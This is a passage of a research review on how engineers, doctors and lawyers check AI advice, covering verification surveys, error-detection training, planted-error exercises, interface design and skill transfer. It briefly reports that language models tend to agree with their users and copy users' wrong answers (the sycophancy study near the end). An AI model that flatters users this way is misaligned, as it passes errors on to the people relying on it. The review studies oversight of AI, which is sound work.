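Some of the most detailed evidence in physical engineering comes from a course in statics, the study of forces on objects that don't move. Mechanical, civil and structural engineers build on it. Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, surveyed students at Boston University at the start and end of a semester and analysed data from 105 of the 196 enrolled. One question asked what students did, if anything, to check an AI's answer. A student's response could fall into more than one category.

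| What students said they did | Start (100 students) | End (99 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem again themselves | 25 | 30 |
| Traced the AI's steps | 34 | 26 |
| Compared it with course materials | 13 | 16 |
| Compared it with online sources | 8 | 14 |
| Checked little, or only sometimes | 5 | 12 |

Solving a problem again can catch errors that tracing the AI's steps misses. Suppose a six-metre beam rests on a support at each end, and a diagram shows a 12 kN load two metres from the left end. The left support then carries 8 kN and the right one 4 kN. An AI misreads the diagram, puts the load two metres from the right end, and gets 4 kN on the left and 8 kN on the right. A student who traces the steps finds correct arithmetic and forces that still add up to 12 kN, while one who starts again from the diagram gets 8 kN on the left and sees that something is wrong. Solving the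 problem again takes longer, though, and only works for someone who could have solved it without the AI.

The shift from tracing to solving is encouraging, but more students also reported checking very little. Part of that rise may reflect wider use of AI, since the share of students who had never used it for mechanics fell from 33% to 6%. The figures also depend on students' honesty and on AI models that sorted the written answers into categories, without a human-coded sample to validate the sorting. Large majorities agreed that they could tell whether an AI's solution was correct, but the survey did not test this.

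Students in one of the course's three sections also watched nine AI demonstrations of 10 to 15 minutes each. In one, the instructor uploaded course problems and the class looked at how well the model answered them. In others, the instructor used AI to build software for designing a truss, a framework of connected bars. Of 60 students who attended at least one demonstration, 25 said they had changed how they used AI at least somewhat, and 21 said they had not changed it at all. Geng and colleagues treat the comparison of grades between this section and the others as uninformative because it had a different instructor and students were not randomly assigned to it.

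They also report a lack of earlier research that followed how engineering students use and verify AI over a semester of a core problem-solving course. Their study begins to fill that gap, but it does not show whether teaching helps, and checking a textbook beam problem is very different from reviewing the plans for a bridge.

### What automated checks cannot settle in a plant

Professional engineers may soon have many more automated checks to rely on. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026) proposes storing the whole design of a chemical plant as linked, machine-readable files. AI agents would suggest changes, and software would test every change before an engineer reviewed it. The simplest tests would check the files' format. Others would check that a valve on one drawing also appears in the instrument list and the 3D model, that mass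 and energy balance, and that hazardous equipment has enough space around it.

Such checks would probably have caught much of what went wrong for Engineer A in the NSPE's hypothetical. Software can easily find dimensions that don't line up. It can also find a missing safety feature if someone has turned the local regulation into a rule and applied it to that site. But an engineer still has to notice when a rule is missing or doesn't apply, as with the brace in compression.

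Another difficulty is that a change in one discipline can affect another. If an agent moves a pipe out of a walkway, the new route changes the pressure drop, which can change the pump's workload and the size of control valve needed. An engineer who looks only at the new drawing will see that the walkway is clear but will miss these effects. The files would need to link all these parts before a test could trace them. Even then, some qualities are hard to write as rules. Schweidtmann and Demeyer give the example of a pipe layout that is easy to maintain, which experienced engineers recognise at a glance.

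Another AI could review such things, but they argue that an agent built on the same model as the designer is not truly independent. They would treat its opinion as evidence for a human reviewer and leave approval to an accountable engineer. Mistakes are also harder to correct than in most software. A company can often withdraw a faulty program within minutes, but a wrongly specified pressure vessel may already be built by the time someone notices the error.

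The proposal illustrates its argument with a workflow but does not test it, and Demeyer founded a company that develops software for AI-assisted plant engineering. Still, the proposal acknowledges that junior engineers learn much of their craft from routine checking, so if agents take over that work, the profession will need another way to teach people to recognise a bad layout.

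## How should practice in finding errors be designed?

Practice in finding errors probably works best when it gives people many cases with established answers and prompt feedback. Most of the evidence comes from airport security and laboratory search tasks, so it can guide the design of exercises for AI advice but cannot prove that they work. It also points to a problem with existing courses, whose exercises often contain many errors to find. Good AI tools make few errors, and people miss a larger share of errors when they are rare.

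### What practice adds to a warning

Warning people that errors exist doesn't show them what an error looks like. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later relied less blindly on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were no better at resisting a wrong diagnosis, a failure they had not experienced in training. A lawyer who has been misled by an invented case may likewise learn to look up every citation but still accept a misapplied rule.

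The design of practice matters as well as the amount. At one European airport, screeners spent about 20 minutes a week on a program that showed them X-ray images of bags, corrected each answer and chose harder images as they improved. Within six months, they were much better at telling bags that contained threats from harmless ones. Colleagues who started at the same level and practised for as long on a simpler program did not improve.

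In error management training, the trainer sets hard tasks, gives little guidance and tells trainees to welcome their own errors as something to learn from. Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. On average, this training beat the alternatives by 0.44 standard deviations, which puts the average trainee ahead of about 67% of the comparison group. The advantage was 0.56 on tests given after training and 0.80 on tasks that differed in structure from those in the training. Results varied a lot, however, and in two of the studies it cites, trainees did better by half to three-quarters of a standard deviation when they followed step-by-step instructions or tried to avoid errors.

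In many of these studies, people learned to use software and were then tested on how well they did a task themselves, not on how well they spotted someone else's mistakes. Keith and Frese also think the method works only if the task shows learners when they have gone wrong. Software often does, because a wrong command visibly fails. But a doctor who accepts bad advice may see no sign of the mistake, so an exercise in auditing advice has to show learners when they have missed an error. Planting errors, as the Auckland programming course did, is one way to do this.

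### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets, using millions of searches by people playing a game in which they looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of that gap may exist because players had less practice recognising the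 rarest items.

The rarity of a target seems to affect people's willingness to flag it more than their ability to recognise it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, response bias shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Small studies found the largest shifts, so 1.8 may be too high, but the direction was consistent. A doctor who does well on a course and then misses errors in the clinic may therefore still know how to recognise them.

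Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave feedback after every image, perhaps because hearing "correct, nothing there" hundreds of times teaches people to expect nothing. Removing feedback is also risky, because in some classification tasks without it, people broadened their idea of the target as it became rarer. A reviewer of AI advice who gets no feedback might similarly start flagging trivial points of wording.

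Wolfe's team tested seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. If the same is true of reading advice, a test at the end of an error-filled workshop would test people when they are most alert, and that alertness might be gone by the following week.

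In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. They scattered 50 extra trials among these, each with a T that they circled in red after the student answered. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. In a later version with two targets and eye tracking, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. But when all the added targets were of one kind, students got no better at finding the other kind. A further experiment suggested that the added trials helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the gain.

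Chen and Howe had less success with planted images. Their volunteers, who were not radiologists, looked for faint targets, including fuzzy discs that stood in for tumours. Only 4% of the test images contained a target, and planted images raised the overall share to 44%. The researchers compared planting with the Australian practice of having two people read each image, keeping the total workload the same. Planting raised both hits and false alarms but did not convincingly improve sensitivity, so the researchers advised against a clinical trial.

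The two results are probably compatible. A clear T is unmistakable once someone looks at it, so searching more carefully adds few false alarms. A fuzzy disc looks much like a harmless one, so a person who expects more targets will also flag more doubtful discs. AI advice contains both types of error. An invented case is like the T, because looking it up shows whether it exists, whereas a misapplied guideline is more like the disc, because recognising it takes judgement. Frequent planted errors should therefore help more with the first type than the second, although reading a page of advice differs from searching an image and may not follow the same pattern.

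### Planting threats in real luggage

Airports already plant fake threats in screeners' real work. Threat image projection is software that occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the fake image removed. The system also alerts screeners when they have missed a fictional one.

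*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed almost 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport aimed to put a fictional threat in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the screeners' results with those from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle in real prohibited items. Screeners who caught one standard deviation more of the fictional threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Overall, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the fictional ones.

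So the system is a useful test of screeners, although it makes them look somewhat better than they are. The study does not show that the system improves detection, because it had no comparison group working without it. Catch rates rose over the four years, but the screeners may have become familiar with images they had seen before. Screeners also stop many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids, so the system could not measure false alarms, and a screener who merely became more suspicious would have looked more skilful.

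Planted threats can also be easier to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from an airport's system. About one in six images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Their model implied that if the badly aligned threats had looked naturally aligned, screeners would have missed 6.5 percentage points more of them, but the airport's overall miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Planted errors in text could also be too easy to spot if, for instance, a teacher writes the false sentence in a different style from the model's.

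### An exercise for clinic doctors

The exercise proposed below applies these findings to doctors at a hypothetical group of clinics where a language model comments on each consultation, as one did in the Kenyan clinics. No trial has tested the exercise as a whole.

The clinics start with 400 finished consultations and remove everything that could identify a patient. Three senior doctors write down what safe advice would contain before they see the AI's version. Comparing the two exposes the AI's own errors, which go into the exercise unchanged. The senior doctors then plant others, modelled on mistakes in the clinics' records: a misread abbreviation, a guideline that does not support the claim, a missing pregnancy test, a cut-off meant for sea level. The exercise has to include every kind of error, because the students in Becker and colleagues' study did not get better at finding the kind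 of target that the researchers never planted.

The senior doctors grade how much harm each error would do if someone followed the advice, and a pilot group shows how hard the error is to find. These two grades need to be separate because an obvious error can still kill someone. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images once the average catch rate approaches 90%, since these images no longer distinguish strong screeners from weak ones. The clinics can do the same with easy errors.

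Every altered case also has a correct version, and each doctor sees only one of the two, so the patient's details don't reveal whether the advice is wrong. Some of the correct advice should be surprising, such as a rare drug reaction that is the right diagnosis. Otherwise doctors could score well by flagging whatever they did not expect. To get credit for finding an error, they have to mark the faulty line or name what is missing, and say what they would do instead. Flagging a sound line in a faulty answer counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

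Doctors review 20 cases a week, which takes perhaps 40 minutes. For each case, they write a short plan, open the AI's advice, and accept, amend or reject it. In the first month, the advice contains an error in half of the cases. After each case, the doctor learns whether the advice was wrong, why, and which check would have exposed the error. The share of cases with errors then falls to a quarter and later to 8%, roughly the rate of harmful responses in Kenya. At 8%, doctors get all feedback at the end of the session, so that they do not hear "nothing wrong" after almost every case. The evidence for that last step is thin, because Caruso and colleagues had only one publication that tested feedback given in blocks.

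The clinics track catch rates and false-alarm rates together, separately for each kind of error. Individual scores take a long time to become reliable. In the airport data, scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 125 fictional threats per screener on average, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Reaching 0.8, which Buser and colleagues recommend when a score has consequences for someone, took 214. At 20 cases a week with errors in half of them, a doctor would see 125 errors in about 13 weeks. With errors in 8% of cases, it would take 78 weeks. The figures for doctors could differ, but a clinic should not discipline anyone over a few months of misses at the low rate. The clinic could still learn a good deal from the group, since 30 doctors would together see about 200 errors a month at that rate.

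### What planted errors cost

Those 30 doctors would spend 20 hours a week on the exercise, not counting the senior doctors' time. Greater vigilance may also slow ordinary work. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, when the researchers had planted extra targets, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

Planting errors can also make doctors trust AI advice too little or too much. Doctors who think any line may contain a planted error could start rejecting good advice. Buser and colleagues raise the opposite concern about airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional threat. Similarly, a doctor who flags something odd and learns that nobody planted it could wrongly conclude that it is correct.

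The greatest danger is that someone acts on a planted error. A fictional bomb exists only on the screen, and the system removes it before the bag moves on. But a false dose in a real patient's notes could end up in a prescription before anyone reveals the exercise. A planted citation could reach a court, and a planted dimension could end up in a building. The exercise therefore uses finished cases on a separate system, although doctors then know they are practising and may be unusually alert. To check real work without planting anything, the clinics could have senior doctors re-read a random sample of live advice and record what each doctor did with it. But at an 8% error rate, they would have to read an average of 12 or 13 responses to find one harmful one.

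### Changing the workflow instead

An employer could instead change how people receive the AI's advice, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making advice harder to accept without thought. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but took more effort. The experiments with dermatologists and teaching-video experts cannot show how much answering first helps, because every participant answered first. However, the dermatologists tended to keep their first answers whether right or wrong, which suggests that committing first may protect bad judgements as well as good ones.

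Warnings are easier to provide than practice but seem to help less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to AI errors and reports the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. For example, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. But telling people where a particular AI tends to fail improved both their checking and their reliance on it in three kinds of task. Such specific warnings are arguably a brief form of training as well as a part of the interface design.

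Blanchard and colleagues also report that highlighting words a model generated with low confidence can change what people do. But highlighting cannot mark omissions, and it fails when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Links to sources did better in their review, probably because they make checking easier, and people relied less on wrong answers that included links. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

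Mishra and colleagues tested whether people are more careful when they can see that an AI's sources of evidence disagree. They asked 240 members of the public to judge whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave everyone an overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time, and half of the participants also saw its conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts also shown |
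|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |

The extra information made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was right. This effect came from cars on which the photographs and specifications agreed. Seeing them conflict made no detectable difference. The researchers had deliberately chosen cars for which agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right, though in real work it may well do so. Participants treated agreement as proof without any evidence that it was. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict means.

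### Can design replace knowledge?

One reason to rely on software design is that training may not fix lapses of attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. A required step in the software also reaches everyone, including those who skipped the course, and still works at the end of a long shift. Displaying ChatGPT's reliability improved the scores of doctors who already had AI training.

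The argument for knowledge is that people must understand a signal before they can act on it. Some of the freelance programmers accepted insecure code despite a warning because they thought the code was secure. Software also has little to show when the decisive fact is missing from the record, as with the patient whose stent nobody had written down.

Both arguments seem right, each about different kinds of errors. Software can do most citation lookups, so training people to do them by hand may be a poor use of their time. For omissions and misapplied rules, a good workflow can prompt professionals to ask the right question, but they still need the expertise to answer it.

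A fair comparison would randomly assign professionals to training, a changed workflow, both or neither. Training and the workflow change should take equal time. For a doctor with 60 consultations a week, an extra 30 seconds on each takes as much time in a week as one half-hour class. The test should come months later, include natural and planted errors at the rates found in everyday work, and count catches and false alarms for each kind of error. The study would also have to be large. If training raised the catch rate from 44%, the EduPanel experts' figure, to 54%, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require about 390 errors with training and 390 without. At an error rate of 8%, that means almost 10,000 pieces of advice in total, and more once the analysis allows for each doctor judging many cases. Detecting an equally large interaction between training and workflow would take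 about four times as many.

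## Which auditing skills carry over to new tasks, tools and disciplines?

A course can only train people on some cases and AI tools, and the ones they meet later at work will be different. Whether the training still helps depends on which part of the skill it taught. Subject knowledge lets a doctor see that a diagnosis doesn't fit the patient. Knowledge of how AI fails lets a user anticipate problems such as invented citations. Checking habits include tracing a claim to its source and writing down an answer before reading the AI's.

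| | New task in the same field | New AI model | Another discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Partly, since specialties differ | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Knowledge of how AI fails | Partly, since failures vary by topic | General points yes, specific ones often not | General points only |
| Checking habits | Probably, if people remember to use them | Mostly | Probably for lookups, much less for judgement |

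Most of these answers are inferences from related research, because hardly anyone has trained people to catch AI errors on one task and then measured how often they catch them on a different one.

### What research on transfer predicts

Transfer means using a skill learned on one task in a different task, tool or discipline. Psychologists call it near transfer when the two situations are similar and far transfer when they differ. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and found that they improved much less on other sizes and shapes. Thorndike concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements". If so, looking up a citation should carry over from tax law to criminal law, because the steps are the same. Judging whether a defence is available should carry over much less,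 because the rules and relevant facts differ.

Later research has mostly found that far transfer is weak. For example, people who play brain-training games get better at the games and at similar tasks but show little improvement in general reasoning.

Situations can also differ in several ways at once. Barnett and Ceci's 2002 taxonomy lists six: the field of knowledge, the place, the time since training, the purpose, the social setting and the form of the task. For a doctor who takes a workshop with colleagues in March and uses an AI alone on a ward in November, most of these have changed, even though the field is still medicine. The taxonomy also covers whether people have to recognise for themselves that a skill applies. An exercise that begins "find the error" removes this step, which people have to do themselves on an ordinary working day.

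*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) adapts this work to checking claims. Near transfer involves new claims in the same field that rest on similar evidence. Intermediate transfer stays in the field but needs a different kind of evidence, and far transfer uses the same strategy in another field. For a lawyer who has practised checking case citations, near transfer might mean checking the citations in another brief, intermediate transfer checking an amendment to a statute, and far transfer checking a clinical trial cited in a medical report.

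### Subject knowledge

Waldock and colleagues asked 148 final-year medical students at Imperial College London whether GPT-3.5 had answered ten multiple-choice exam questions correctly. Five of its answers were wrong. The median share of students who judged an answer correctly was 61%, or 56% after the researchers excluded those whose justification was vague or inaccurate.

The results for individual questions are more informative. Among students who responded, between 59% and 83% caught each wrong answer, but only 47% to 64% accepted each right one. The average catch rate was about 71% and the average false-alarm rate about 43%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7 and a response bias (c) of about −0.2. The EduPanel experts had a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but the students seem to have been more suspicious than those experts and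 less able to tell good output from bad. The students also knew they were there to judge the AI, and the share who responded fell from 98% on one question to 59% on another.

Students mainly credited pathology and case-based teaching when asked which part of their medical training had helped most. Together, these accounted for 72% of the comments. This is plausible, because many of the students' sound justifications named a specific pathology test. But the answers are self-reported, only 57% of the students answered the question, and the question covered only medical school training. The researchers did not test whether students who knew more pathology caught more errors.

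This sort of knowledge should carry over to a new AI model. A fact about kidney disease that exposes a mistake by GPT-3.5 will expose the same mistake by any later model. But GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and people may need more knowledge to catch a newer one's errors.

Skill at auditing AI advice carries over less well between specialties. In the skin-lesion pilot, GPs who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice, and Steven Schwartz's experience in state courts was little help with an aviation treaty.

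### Why knowledge of AI failures dates

An apparent shortcut is to tell people where a particular AI tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this with 225 people recruited online, who judged hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The simulated AI was right 95% of the time on most items, but only 40% and 20% of the time on two smaller groups, such as very short reviews or two similar kinds of woodpecker. Some participants saw a note giving the AI's accuracy whenever an item from one of those groups came up.

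In two of the three tasks, people with the AI and the notes did better than people with no AI. But they did not do significantly better overall than people with only the AI in any of the tasks. The notes clearly helped people correct the AI's errors in only one of the six groups, the woodpeckers. Blanchard and colleagues describe the experiment as showing better checking in all three tasks, which overstates the results.

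Knowing where an AI fails is most useful to people who know enough to replace its answer. People working without the AI could tell the two woodpecker species apart fairly well, so a warning was enough to make participants rely on their own judgment. A warning that the AI was bad at short hotel reviews didn't help, probably because participants couldn't tell whether a short review was fake either.

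In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to predict when an AI will fail, separately from whether they can answer the questions themselves. An earlier finding was that teaching people GPT-3.5's weaknesses did not make them more accurate when they answered exam questions with its help. The researchers suspected that people might have learned when to avoid the AI but still not known the answers. So they asked 20 people, before and after teaching, only whether they would use the AI for each question. Eighteen got better at predicting its failures. This is encouraging, but the study was small, had no untaught group, and used the same questions both times.

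The teaching also made participants worse at predicting the AI's failures in some subjects. Their accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. So knowledge of failures may not carry over reliably to a new topic, even with the same model.

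It is even less reliable when the model changes. Stringham and colleagues counted a type of question as worth a warning if the model got at least a third of its answers wrong. In a set of school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each one needs, GPT-3.5 had five such types, which covered 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, so at least four of the five warnings for GPT-3.5 would have been out of date. Someone who still followed them would have rejected a lot of good answers, and even an up-to-date warning would have covered only 11% of GPT-4o's errors.

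Developers work on known failures, and if an error pattern is clear enough to teach, it is also clear enough for them to fix. The errors that remain tend to be more scattered and harder to describe in a short list.

Some error patterns are common to many models. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) tested whether automatic filters built to catch one model's errors also caught those of others. The filters carried over for summaries, where every model's most common error was leaking people's names. They mostly did not carry over for descriptions of molecules, where the models made different mistakes. For TypeScript code, filters built for one model raised too many false alarms on another's output. The study tested filters rather than people, but a user who has learned one model's weaknesses faces the same problem when switching to another.

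General lessons last longer, but they give little help in finding a particular error. For example, it will probably remain true for some time that fluent text can be wrong and that models tend to agree with their users. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), high-school students solved maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Some were randomly assigned to first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Students followed 52.1% of the wrong advice. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make students reject more of the correct advice.

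Urging people to be sceptical seems to work no better. Peters and Scharlau ran two image-classification experiments in which the AI's advice became worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve participants' performance and tended to harm it, according to a summary by TRR 318, the German research project behind the work.

Teaching people how to learn a new tool's weaknesses may be more useful than giving them a list. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted how much they relied on a model within a few interactions when they found out the right answer each time. At work, professionals often don't find out, or find out months later. A clinic or law firm could keep a few dozen old cases with established answers and have staff try each new version of a tool on them. Staff would then learn roughly how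 far to trust the tool, but would still have to judge each answer.

### Do checking habits travel better?

The best evidence that auditing skills carry over comes from a French middle school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In small groups, the pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer they got, and revising the prompt or asking follow-up questions. The practice tasks came from outside science. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

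| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested prompt when it was poor | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used the suggested prompt when it was good | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at telling answers to good prompts from answers to poor ones when they judged whether the chatbot was correct. This suggests they had some skill and were not just more suspicious. Questionnaires on the pupils' attitudes to AI and awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved.

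A habit practised in some subjects carried over to another, at least for two days. But the groups may have differed from the start, because the school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable and the researchers excluded 27 pupils who attended it but missed the test. The errors also came mainly from vague prompts, and the workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, the habit that matters most for a lawyer or doctor.

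Puppart and Aru's students only read a text, but comparing their study with Clerc and colleagues' doesn't establish that practice works better than reading, because only Puppart and Aru's study was randomised and the two used quite different tasks. An advantage for practice would, however, fit the earlier evidence that warnings do less than practice.

Training people to use AI does not necessarily teach them to check it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to prompt it well. About half worked on ideas for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4, and the prompt training slightly improved the quality of their work.

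The other participants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential. The researchers designed this task to be too hard for GPT-4. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

| Brand task | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

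The consultants with prompt training did worst. The size of the gap between the two GPT-4 groups is uncertain (95% confidence interval from about one point in favour of the training to about 22 points against it), but the training didn't protect them. They also finished sooner, which suggests they checked less. Graders who did not know the right answer rated recommendations as more coherent if they were written with GPT-4, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a manager reading them might not have noticed the errors either.

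The percentages come from one task and a model that developers have long since replaced, so they are weak evidence about consultants today. The general problem may last longer. A course that makes people better at using AI on tasks it does well can lead them to use it just as readily on tasks it does badly, and the two kinds of task can look equally difficult.

Good prompting also cannot remove mistakes that users bring with them. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and prompting, then had them work on a ranking problem in conversation with a model. The teaching improved the model's advice, because the model copied users' wrong rankings less often. But users' errors still spread into its answers, and when that happened the users' final results were worse. The same problem could undermine the Mayo workshop's habit of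 asking a question again in different words, since a doctor who has misread a scan will probably repeat the misreading in every version.

### How little anyone has tested directly

Trattner describes one of the few studies to test people on new material after a delay. In it, 552 US adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw an AI's verdict first, some saw the evidence and had to commit to a judgement before seeing the verdict, and some worked from sources without the AI. After a median of eight days, 474 of them judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI.

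People who had practised answering before they saw the AI's verdict did no better than those who had seen the verdict first. Their odds of being right were about 21% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% lower to no difference. This is a mild reason to doubt that answering first builds lasting skill. It is little evidence about auditing, though, because the AI's verdicts were always correct, so nobody practised catching an error. The study also had no group without practice, so it can't show whether anyone learned anything.

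Trattner also summarises a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, in which talking to an AI helped people judge claims at the time but did not detectably improve their unaided accuracy from one session to the next. *Transferable XAI* (2026) is more relevant to new tools because it examines whether people can apply their understanding of one AI system to a related one. But it asks them to predict the system's outputs, which is different from noticing that an output is wrong.

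No published experiment appears to have trained doctors, lawyers or engineers to catch one AI's errors and then measured their catch rates and false-alarm rates with another AI or in another specialty. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the type of content to see whether people check some types more carefully. The most hopeful related result comes from Keith and Frese, who found that error management training had a large advantage on tasks unlike those practised, though many of the studies they reviewed did not test people on judging someone else's work.

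### Is checking easier than doing the work?

Another way to predict which auditing skills carry over is to ask how much competence each check requires. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check takes little effort and doesn't require redoing the work. For example, a student who could not have solved an equation can put the AI's answer back into it and see whether the two sides match. An unbounded check has no such test. Deciding whether an equation is a good model of a growing population takes almost as much competence as building the model, and perhaps more, since a plausible error can be harder to catch than to avoid.

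When there is no easy way to check AI's work, checking it takes competence that people have traditionally built by doing the work themselves. The usual plan, in which AI does the work and people check it, may therefore undermine itself. Osano calls this problem the "verification instability" and recommends that students delegate only what they can verify independently.

The argument includes no new data, but simple invented examples from each profession show where it seems right and where it is overstated.

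A doctor asks an AI what dose of paracetamol to give a feverish child who weighs 12 kg, and it suggests 180 mg. Anyone with a reference book can confirm that figure, because the reference dose is 15 mg per kilogram. But the child is also drowsy and has a stiff neck, which could mean meningitis. Recognising that the advice is dangerously incomplete, even though the dose is correct, takes clinical knowledge.

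A lawyer asks an AI whether a client can leave an office lease early, and gets the answer that the lease allows it on 30 June with six months' notice, so a letter on 1 December will be in time. A trainee can confirm this by reading the clause and counting the months. But the same clause requires the tenant to hand back the office empty, and the client plans to leave some partition walls behind. A trainee might not realise that this raises a question of property law about whether the office would count as empty.

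An engineer asks an AI for the greatest bending moment in a six-metre floor beam that rests on a support at each end and carries 10 kN per metre. The AI answers 45 kNm. The standard formula is the load per metre times the square of the span, divided by eight, and 10 × 36 / 8 is 45. But that load is based on ordinary office furniture, and the client wants to fill the room with archive shelving, which is far heavier. Checking the answer with the formula would not reveal this mistake, because the calculation is correct for the load the engineer gave.

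All three examples support Osano's main claim. The arithmetic and the reading take little training and would be much the same in any profession, but the missing diagnosis, the partitions and the shelving each require someone who knows the field.

But "nearly full competence" seems too strong. A person could learn to ask what a room will be used for without being able to design the beam. Much of the expertise lies in knowing which questions to ask, and experts can write some of those down. With a list of danger signs in feverish children, a nurse or a parent can catch possible meningitis without being able to treat it. Proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs line by line, do something similar in mathematics, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Lists and programs like these turn some unbounded checks into bounded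 ones, but they cover only the problems that someone anticipated.

Researchers could test the argument by having the same people do tasks unaided and then audit an AI's work on similar ones. If Osano is right, people who are bad at the tasks should still catch most errors when there is an easy way to check for them, but few when there isn't. The existing evidence is limited but supports this prediction. It includes the GPs' results and a 2003 study, cited by Osano, in which undergraduates were often poor at judging whether a proof was valid and relied on surface features such as its format.

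This suggests that universities could teach law, medical and engineering students in one shared course to trace sources, repeat calculations and try out a new tool on cases with known answers. Each faculty would still have to teach its own students to notice details specific to their field, such as the stiff neck, the partitions or the shelving.

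## Do experienced professionals lose skill when they work with AI?

Catching a misapplied rule or a missing item usually takes knowledge that a professional built up by doing the work. Once AI does much of that work, the knowledge could fade. This is deskilling, the loss through disuse of a skill that a person once had. (Beginners may instead never acquire the skill, because AI did the work they would have learned from, but that is a separate problem.)

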